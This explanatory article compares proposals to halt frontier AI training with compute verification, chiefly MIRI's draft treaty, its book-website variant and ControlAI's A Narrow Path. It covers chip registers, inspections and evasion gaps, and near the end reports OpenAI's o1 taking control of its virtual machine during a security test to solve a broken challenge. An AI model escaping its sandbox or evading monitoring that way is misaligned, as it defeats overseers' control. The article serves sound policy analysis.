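# Published plans that pair a halt on frontier AI training with building compute verification

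## Why would a halt on frontier AI need a verification system built alongside it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train them. Since 2023 researchers and campaign groups have proposed stopping that training for months, years or decades, because they fear that far more capable systems would escape human control or hand great destructive power to whoever ran them. A halt means a binding stop on training above a stated limit, by law or by agreement between states. A company that pauses by its own choice has not halted in this sense, and neither has a country that only slows its companies down. Most of the recent plans join the halt to a second undertaking, compute verification: checking, by means that a rival government can trust, where the world's AI chips are and what they are doing. ("Compute"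 is the field's word for the chips and the calculations they perform.)

### Training, inference and how to measure them

Training makes a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a network and adjusting its billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs become useful. Inference is running the finished model, as a chatbot does with every answer. On a single chip the two look much alike, since both are long streams of basic arithmetic, but they differ in how much data the chips must exchange. Training goes in steps, and according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of them must work as one machine. Inference on a large model needs a group of between a few dozen and a few hundred closely linked chips, and each group needs almost no data from the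 others.

William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus in November 2026 that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, probably took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months. These are data-centre processors, usually compared with Nvidia's H100.

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. This is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the running time in seconds, and the fraction of peak speed the chips reach in practice. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so a hundred thousand of them running for five months (13 million seconds) at 40 per cent of peak would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, people compare stocks of them in H100-equivalents, counting a chip with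 twice the computing power of an H100 as two.

Training FLOP is only a proxy for a model's capability, and the relationship between the two changes as methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. A halt with a fixed FLOP limit would therefore allow more capable models each year, and its inspectors would have to watch for ever smaller groups of chips.

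### Why rivals would not stop on trust

Suppose the American and Chinese governments both believe that a mutual halt would be better than a race. Each still reasons that if the other trains in secret, stopping means falling behind, and that if the other stops, training in secret would bring a large advantage. Training looks like the better choice either way, so both train. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses this prisoner's dilemma to explain why states cannot reach some deals that all of them would prefer. Scher and Thiergart, in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, add that a cheater keeps most of the gains while the whole world shares the risk.

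Verification reduces the incentive to cheat on a halt, because a government gains little by cheating if it expects its rival to catch it and start training again. Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible partly because new ways of verifying missiles had expanded what negotiators could realistically agree to. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

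Nobody has got that far with AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its pace. But according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he accepts that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he calls the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

Some analysts doubt that a country that slows down alone would necessarily lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. If American companies slowed, Chinese companies would have less to follow, and the article concludes that Washington could regulate without a deal. That may well be right for a slowdown. But a lead of about a year cannot last through a ten-year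 halt, so a plan for a long halt has to bind the rival too. Scher and Thiergart similarly concede that tight export controls on chips and very strong security around American models might make an agreement unnecessary, at least in the short term.

A long halt also gets harder to maintain over time. Chip factories keep producing unless the agreement stops them, so a government that broke the deal in its fifth year would reach the frozen frontier faster than one that broke it in its first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how long cooperation can last under these conditions. Halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation sustainable through about month 32, while doubling that cost makes it unsustainable from the start. The exact month depends on the assumptions, and I would not rely on it, but it is plausible that a halt can last longer when monitoring costs less.

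### What the 2023 letter left out

The best-known call for a stop, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause "should be public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but did not describe how anyone would verify it. If the companies did not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter listed the tracking of "large pools of computational capability" among the things that developers and policymakers should build in parallel with the pause.

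Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, and conceded that the wider governance measures would take longer than six months. It also replied to the fear of foreign rivals, saying that six months was too short for them to catch up. That reply has some force for a six-month pause but none for the halts of ten or twenty years that later plans propose. This is largely why those plans specify inspectors, chip counts and hardware, while the letter said only that the pause should be verifiable.

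By 2026, public demands had shifted in the same direction. In July, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI by regulation when Nautilus reported on the question in November.

### Ways of checking what chips are doing

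Scher and Thiergart's survey is the fullest catalogue of verification methods, with rough estimates from November 2024 of how feasible each one is and how long it would take to prepare. They assume the opponent is a government ready to spend billions of dollars on deceiving its inspectors.

Three kinds of check could begin with the chips that exist now.

A chip register lists who owns each AI chip and where it is, and inspectors can check whether the list is complete against records of manufacture and sale. Scher and Thiergart think a register is feasible in under a year. New chips are easier to track than those already sold because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, and *The Closing Window* (2026) also rates the difference as considerable. Fithian is hopeful about tracing the millions of chips already in use, because equipment this expensive shows up in sales and tax records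 and a business that hides a purchase loses the tax savings. His argument applies better to companies than to a government that buys chips in order to hide them.

Inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips using their unique identifiers, and install cameras and monitored gates so that chips cannot leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart expect that counting could be set up in under a year and continuous monitoring in under two, and they cite the START nuclear treaty as a precedent for the monitored gates. The obstacle is political, because governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings they may regard as strategic.

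Operators can limit the links between chips by dividing a data centre into small groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry the text that goes into and out of a model, but not the large volume of intermediate results that chips must exchange at each step of large-scale training. Inspectors can check the wiring without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take less than a year to prepare. Images and video may need more capacity than the limits allow, and progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over many weakly linked sites, could make the method less effective.

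Measuring power and network traffic falls in between. Sensors outside the chips record electricity use and data flows, whose patterns often differ between training and inference. The equipment is ordinary, but an operator could disguise a training run by making it perhaps 20 per cent slower, a delay that a state could easily accept. The method becomes much more robust if inspectors are allowed to read the code briefly while they record the patterns of permitted work, then compare later readings with that baseline. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this version would be ready in under two years.

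The remaining methods need development.

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations, since the delay in its replies limits how far away it can be. More ambitious designs put a secure processor beside the AI chip to log or block forbidden work. Both sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for such add-on boxes and two to five for new chips with the security built in, including the time to replace the existing stock. Harack and colleagues are warier of new on-chip features, partly because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They think separate hardware, for instance in the network equipment, might be ready after as little as several months of focused work.

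Inspectors could verify a halt by re-running declared workloads. The operator keeps a detailed log of what its chips did, including saved states of the model, and inspectors repeat small segments to see whether the results match. Once they have accounted for enough of the chips' working hours, too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run. They have to do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and nobody has built one. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as medium and put its lead time at one to five years.

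The two surveys seem to disagree about how ready verification is. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could probably be verified even if the need comes very soon. Most of the gap comes from how much access each survey assumes inspectors will have. Harack and colleagues look for methods that protect each state's secrets, while Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors who can enter facilities and read the code can make up for missing technology. The surveys' agreement on other points should count for somewhat less, since Scher is also an author of the Harack report. Two years after the MIRI survey, Fithian still described the tools as under development and some way from solid.

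### Two kinds of restart

A halt is easiest to check when the chips are off, because a data centre without power cannot train models. Keeping them off is also very expensive, since businesses, hospitals and ordinary users rely on the same chips for inference. Plans therefore let chips return to permitted use while the halt continues. A data centre closes at the start and reopens to run existing models once its operators have limited the links between its chips, or once some other check can show that it is not training. This reopening is separate from resumption, which means restarting frontier training under agreed conditions.

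Verifying a halt and verifying that permitted training is safe call for different tools. Power readings and link limits can give evidence that no large training run is under way, but they give inspectors almost no evidence about whether a permitted run follows agreed safety rules. For that, Scher and Thiergart look to re-running computations and to methods that examine the code. A government could therefore be able to police a halt and still lack the means to let training resume safely.

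### Three possible orders

Because the crude checks are available now and the refined ones are years away, every plan has to choose when to stop.

A plan can halt training first and improve verification during the halt, relying on shut-down chips and resident inspectors until better tools replace them. This saves the most time but depends most on the weakest checks. MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes this order in its November 2025 draft agreement, as does the campaign group ControlAI in *A Narrow Path* (October 2024). The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is a domestic version, in which companies could have to use all their compute for inference until other measures let training resume.

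A plan can build verification first and halt later, which gives better checks but lets training continue in the meantime. A 2025 proposal for a global compute "pause button" takes this approach. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines another such plan, Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

A plan can also replace the hardware during the halt. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (October 2026), summarise the "hardwired pause" that they and more than twenty co-authors proposed that month. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to chips fit only for inference, and the older chips would gradually go out of service. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing such chips would take two years or more, before mass production. The old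 chips would still need monitoring until the new ones arrive, so this plan too would begin with registers and checks on existing data centres.

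## In what order would MIRI's draft agreement halt training, gather chips and verify their use?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would adopt its fifteen articles first, and other countries would join later. The signatories would stop work that leads towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task. The halt could last decades if necessary, but people would still be able to use existing AI models.

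Under the draft agreement, the limits on training bind from the day it enters into force. Governments then have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and bring them under monitoring. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, at first mostly in person, while a technical body works on better methods. But an appendix to the paper describes a slower route in which the checks come before the limits.

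### Limits from the first day

Under Article IV, governments would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the frontier. The 100,000-chip run in the previous section, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 500 times as large. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24, would also have exceeded the limit. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead and set the cap low. The low cap also leaves some margin in case training methods improve. They cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a cap below what already exists.

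A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training that adapts or improves a finished model. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can forbid people to build much stronger models from those copies, though they cannot recall the copies themselves.

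A developer needs permission for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It must report the run in advance, with the code, the data and the expected size. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

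The technical body can grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and similar work, and these can go above 10^24 FLOP. Either of the two leading governments can block an exception.

### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council has the final say. It begins with two members, the United States and China, and can admit more. It makes new decisions only by consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body receives the registers of chips, coordinates inspections and updates the technical definitions. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director-general can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that governments must register or the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. Each council member can veto any of the technical body's decisions.

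Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that the two countries lead in AI, that neither would accept an agreement it could not control, and that a small council can amend the rules quickly. Each country would also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered, so neither would need to take the new institution's conclusions on trust.

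### Finding and gathering the chips

Article V requires each government, within 120 days, to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, enter it in a register and place it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections or work together on the same job, so three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected.

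Governments then update the register at least every 90 days. They give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, so a government can't take chips off the register just by reporting them broken.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be monitored. Smaller groups of chips may have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If an American owner refused, Scher and colleagues suggest the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

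The number 16 comes partly from cost. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which puts them beyond almost all hobbyists. It also follows from the training limits, by a short calculation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume an 8-bit run that uses half of the chips' peak speed, so the doubling and the halving cancel out:

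16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

At that speed, 16 unregistered chips running without a break would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the threshold for reporting. They would take two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the ban on new training. Lower precision would not help someone evade these limits, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

The limit on post-training is easier to evade. The same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a group with too few chips for the register could make a forbidden improvement to a published model in under three months. The calculation in the notes covers only the other two limits. Scher and colleagues expect that the technical body might have to lower the threshold, for example to 8 chips, which would double the time to about five months.

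MIRI's Appendix D adds a schedule for the search for chip clusters. It starts with the largest, which are the easiest to find and could exceed the training limits soonest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
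| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Before the agreement takes effect, authorities would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, preparing secure buildings and training staff. On the first day, personnel would go to data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly to stop anyone from removing chips, and owners would have to report every cluster above 16. Over the next nine days, investigators would use sales records and interviews with people who build and maintain data centres to find every cluster above 1,000. They would also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, because sites that normally use so much power would be good places to hide a data centre.

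By day 100 the search has reached clusters of 100, and the smaller ones are moving into monitored buildings, accompanied by international inspectors. The search for clusters between 16 and 100 takes until the second year. Governments would rely heavily on offers to buy or store the chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market to find these. Since most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few facilities, the authorities would quickly be monitoring most of the chips, even though most clusters would still be unregistered.

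The registration deadlines roughly match the time a forbidden run would take, but only for the smallest cluster in each band. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and enters the register by day 10. A cluster of 900 chips would need 13 days, but the authorities might not register it until day 100. An owner of 90 chips who ignored the duty to report them could finish a forbidden run in about 130 days and stay off the register for more than a year afterwards.

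For the smallest clusters, Appendix D is therefore slower than Article V, which would require them to be registered within 120 days. The notes on Article V give an alternative timetable in stages, with 10 days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents, a further 30 for those above 10,000, and so on for smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think stages might suit the pace at which inspectors can expand their work, but would also give governments time to hide chips and set up secret sites. The 120-day deadline is best read as the legal duty and Appendix D as a guess at what would happen.

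### When nobody can check the chips

Article VII sets rules for chips that inspectors cannot yet check, so that a halt can begin before verification is ready. Operators of registered clusters accept continuous on-site checks, and the technical body chooses the methods: inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, declarations of what the chips have been doing, and re-running some of that work. The body can also limit the links between chips, their speed or their numerical precision, so that they can run models but not train large ones. If it judges these measures insufficient, the operator must power the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

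If verification were weak, chips would then sit idle, which gives companies and governments a reason to help improve it. Article VII also puts the technical body in charge of research into new verification methods and requires governments to support it, but leaves the details of that support to an annex. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features on the chips themselves to take years, so the agreement would rely on inspectors first.

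Under Article VI, the technical body also tracks each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until it is installed in a registered cluster. If it cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips until it can. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. China's own chip industry is a partial exception. The council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year, to prevent any country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and quickly training a forbidden model.

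Taiwan poses a legal problem because so much chip production takes place there. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues would encourage it to do the same for AI chips.

Under Article VI, a factory stays closed until the technical body is satisfied with the tracking, whereas under Article VII a registered data centre keeps running until the technical body finds the checks inadequate. As the articles stand, it seems that the United States or China could use its veto to block a finding that would switch off its own data centres. The other could respond with sanctions or a threat to leave, but it could not rely on Article VII to shut them down. A safer text would also keep data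 centres closed until both governments had accepted the checks, but much more computing would be lost.

Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive military and intelligence sites, because governments would otherwise refuse to sign. Those are also the places where a government could most easily hide a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues recognise that unequal treatment might look unfair to other signatories, and they leave the balance to negotiation.

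The switch-off rule applies to training. Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is making a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for such use to matter much. They warn that the checks will become harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement, and may eventually become impossible.

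### Research limits and surprise inspections

AI methods can keep improving even when computation is limited, so Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training over scattered sites. The technical body decides which of these projects may continue under supervision and which must stop. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

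Under Article IX, each government assigns a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The approved list of training techniques also helps inspectors detect forbidden research, because an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized run is evidence of it.

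Article X adds intelligence from satellites and other national sources, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at short notice. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. These inspections are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but, unlike them, need the consensus of the Executive Council. While the council has only two members, the country under suspicion can therefore block an inspection. The other government would learn something from the refusal and would still have its own intelligence, but it would not have seen the site.

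### A slower route in the appendix

Appendix C divides the path to the agreement into six stages, without dates, and the halt arrives only in the fourth.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips and research and start early work on verification. In the second stage, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including where the data centres are, and notify each other of large training runs. Engineers build prototype verification tools. In the third stage, the two governments negotiate the training ban and the other main provisions, and test ways of checking what chips are doing.

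The fifteen articles take effect only then. In the fifth stage, while the halt is in force, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, including how to control such systems and prevent mass unemployment. The sixth stage is the safe development of superintelligence.

The paper describes two sequences. Under the articles, training stops at once and verification follows. In Appendix C, training continues through three stages while governments learn to verify, which is close to the order the same team favoured in May 2025, when it proposed building an "Off Switch" before the halt. Scher and colleagues describe Appendix C as hypothetical, say they are not recommending it, and argue elsewhere in the paper against waiting. They still see value in the stages because governments can act on the early ones now, while the political will for a full agreement is missing, and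 because arms control has usually developed in stages.

The two orders depend on each other more than the paper indicates. The first-day deadline for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents is plausible if authorities have spent the preceding months tracking them, training inspectors and preparing buildings. Much of that work belongs to the first stages of Appendix C. If a sudden crisis led governments to adopt the articles without that work, they would start the search with much less preparation and many more chips would have to be switched off.

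MIRI has since given the slower route more prominence. Its *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, kept the limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and the threshold of 16 chips, but moved a shortened version of the stages out of the appendix and under the heading "A plausible path to adoption". In it, MIRI wrote that it did not particularly expect countries to jump straight to the full agreement, though a frightening accident, a surge of public support or a better understanding among politicians might speed up adoption. The *Summary* presents the stages as plausible, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team had already called them its "recommended rollout phases" in a blog post a week after publishing the draft.

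### The treaty draft on the book's website

The case for stopping comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is closely related to MIRI's draft agreement and has the same training limits, 16-chip threshold, 120 days for consolidation, 90-day updates and 14 days' notice of transfers. According to a footnote, 16 chips is twice the limit that the book treated as clearly safe. The treaty would require chips that cannot be verified to be switched off and factories that cannot be tracked to stop operating.

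The book's and the paper's versions of the agreement differ mainly in who holds power. The book's version would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. This makes the checks stronger in principle, but the two countries that own most of the chips would be less likely to accept them, which is presumably why the paper's version gives each a veto.

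The book's draft has looser rules for approving medium-sized training runs. The developer may go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days, although the agency can give notice that it needs longer. In the paper's version, a lack of reply never counts as approval, and inspectors from both countries have to sign. The paper also adds a second test for a cluster, the total memory attached to its chips, which is meant to catch people who spread a forbidden run over many small groups of chips.

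The book's version restricts more research than the paper's. It restricts all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and nearly any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods, while the paper restricts research only if it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The book's agency could monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, while the paper mentions only their jobs.

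The website is also firmer about the order. It acknowledges that governments might prefer to take smaller steps first, which would keep open the option of a later shutdown, but advises against this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand.

### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both halted without worldwide enforcement, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In a November 2025 post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team responds to the objection that some countries might not join. The team concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk entirely, and that more cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones continued. Companies and the small number of people able to advance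 frontier AI could also move to a country outside the agreement.

The post's plan relies mainly on restricting chips to stop countries outside the agreement from doing forbidden training. Members would not sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and outsiders could not easily replace these because each step of production depends on a few companies in a few countries. The chips those countries already owned would wear out or become obsolete. They could not rent computing power for forbidden training because inspectors would be monitoring members' data centres. Members' citizens and companies could not fund or join forbidden research anywhere in the world.

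Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs covered. Countries that refused could face sanctions and import bans on their AI services. Article XII also allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes against a project that is credibly heading for superintelligence. It requires governments to try sanctions and diplomacy first unless there is an emergency, and to stop once the threat has gone.

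This argument is fairly strong against a country with few chips and no chip industry, but weak against any country that already has a large stock of chips, and the post accepts that all such countries must join. The coalition therefore needs China far more than it needs the next fifty countries. If China stayed out, its growing chip industry would undo much of the embargo's effect, and threatening to strike a nuclear power would be very different from threatening to strike a small state.

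Algorithmic progress could also weaken the embargo. According to the post, research in outside countries might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but this would probably take a compute-poor state many years. A month later, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* published "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year". A country cut off from chips and foreign researchers would presumably progress more slowly than that, but the estimate of "many years" now looks less secure.

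### Cost, surveillance and the ban on research

Scher and colleagues list most of the agreement's drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above what governments accept from nuclear power or any comparable industry, and that existing models would remain available. The reply depends heavily on the 10 per cent. In the 2023 survey they cite, only 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. A government that believed the risk was a hundred times smaller could reasonably reject the agreement or look for a shorter halt. Scher and colleagues allow that a five-year pause might reduce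 the risk substantially, but they plan for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve.

Others object that the draft is too lenient. While the chips exist, a country that broke the agreement could use them at once, so its breakout time, the time needed to build a forbidden system, would be short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a cheater might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues agree that destruction would slow a cheater more, but think strong monitoring, with the will to enforce it, makes destruction unnecessary. Keeping the chips lets people go on using present-day AI and gives countries a reason to join.

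Critics of the search for existing chips point out that newly made chips will soon outnumber the existing ones. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A hidden stock large enough to train a dangerous model would still be large enough if the rest of the world had ten times as many chips.

The charge of authoritarianism is harder to answer. Under the agreement, governments would concentrate AI computing in known buildings, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers under several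 countries' control would be harder to abuse. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Others have only the safeguards to reassure them, and the draft describes those in general terms. When the MIRI Technical Governance Team announced the draft, it promised to consider the threat of authoritarianism in a later post. By September 2026 its blog listed posts on covert projects, non-members and several verification methods, but none on authoritarianism.

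Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea but argue that this ban is unavoidable. They point out that better methods cut the computation needed for training roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years, and the training ban would no longer cover it. At a 60-fold yearly saving, this would take less than fourteen months. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress. A wholly different kind of AI might not need large numbers of chips. Without limits on research, even home computers might eventually need monitoring.

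This is a strong argument that a chip-based halt cannot last for decades while research is unrestricted. Whether governments could enforce the ban is less clear. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work, so agencies could manage to watch them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some training in the subject. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice a large secret programme, but concede that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

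## How does ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" get from a 20-year moratorium to international control?

*A Narrow Path* starts with laws that any government can pass at home and brings in foreign inspectors later, whereas MIRI's draft stops nothing until the United States and China have both signed. ControlAI divides the plan into three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries set up regulators and ban the routes to superintelligence, so that nobody can build it for at least 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, international institutions keep those rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. Phase 2, Flourishing, is the development of powerful AI tools under human control.

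Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained the choice of 20 years in an October 2024 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said a definite number makes policy writers check whether their measures, taken together, would hold that long. Governments also need years to build institutions, and Miotti would rather allow too much time than too little. ControlAI expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years if nobody intervened.

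The moratorium covers only superintelligence. Miotti expects other AI to keep transforming work and education throughout the 20 years. Frontier training might also stop, depending on how strictly regulators applied the Phase 0 bans.

### The treaty draft of 2023

A year earlier, Miotti (2023) proposed a different order in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, starting with an international ban and leaving most of the mechanisms for implementing it until later. He wrote the draft with a co-author while working at the AI company Conjecture.

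"A Narrow Path" proposes that governments ban all AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that limit and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would need audits, risk assessments and information security. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be banned regardless of how much compute they used. The ban would cover possession and use as well as training, with no exception for existing models, so it would restrict ordinary users more than MIRI's draft, which lets them keep their current models.

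The lower limit of 10^21 operations was very low. One server with eight H100s, running at full capacity, would reach it in about a day and a half. The draft also defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so on a literal reading much of a modern run would not count.

The draft would have had each government report the number and location of its own large groups of chips. It required the reporting system to allow the detection of secret facilities but gave no method for finding them. Governments would have promised only to negotiate in good faith over independent inspectors and an international agency. The most practical article, on emergencies, would have had each country rehearse stopping a training run as soon as it crossed the limit and withdrawing access to a dangerous model.

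The treaty would have taken effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. In that case, it would not have bound any country with one.

*A Narrow Path* kept the 2023 draft's ban on superintelligence and its idea of an agency, but changed most of the rest. National law now comes before the treaty. A developer needs a licence to exceed a FLOP limit, whereas the 2023 draft banned any system over the limit. The outright bans are based on what a system can do, and the agency now has a design and a partner organisation.

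### Four prohibitions

ControlAI later condensed Phase 0 into short briefs for legislators. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for any country, proposes a regulator that would enforce four prohibitions on models of every size, including those too small to need a licence.

"A Narrow Path" aims to prevent any AI system from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks. Its prohibition on such systems is hard to enforce directly because, as Miotti complains, nobody has a way to measure machine intelligence. In practice, the plan would rely mostly on its other three prohibitions to close off routes to superintelligence.

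"A Narrow Path" would ban AI systems from improving other AI systems. The ban applies only to what ControlAI calls found systems, which are programs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a clear violation would be GPT-4 giving considerable help in developing GPT-5. Engineers could still improve AI themselves, and Nvidia could still use AI to design chips. Miotti acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers, and he left borderline cases to the courts.

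When the plan came out, one reader objected that this rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI answered that the definition of found systems excludes most software. It does, but nearly every AI product people now use, including ChatGPT, is a found system, so the exclusion would help AI companies little.

"A Narrow Path" would prohibit AI systems capable of escaping the environment in which they run. Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a broken challenge in a 2024 security test. It gained control of the virtual machine around it, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It got past one of the barriers but never left the server.

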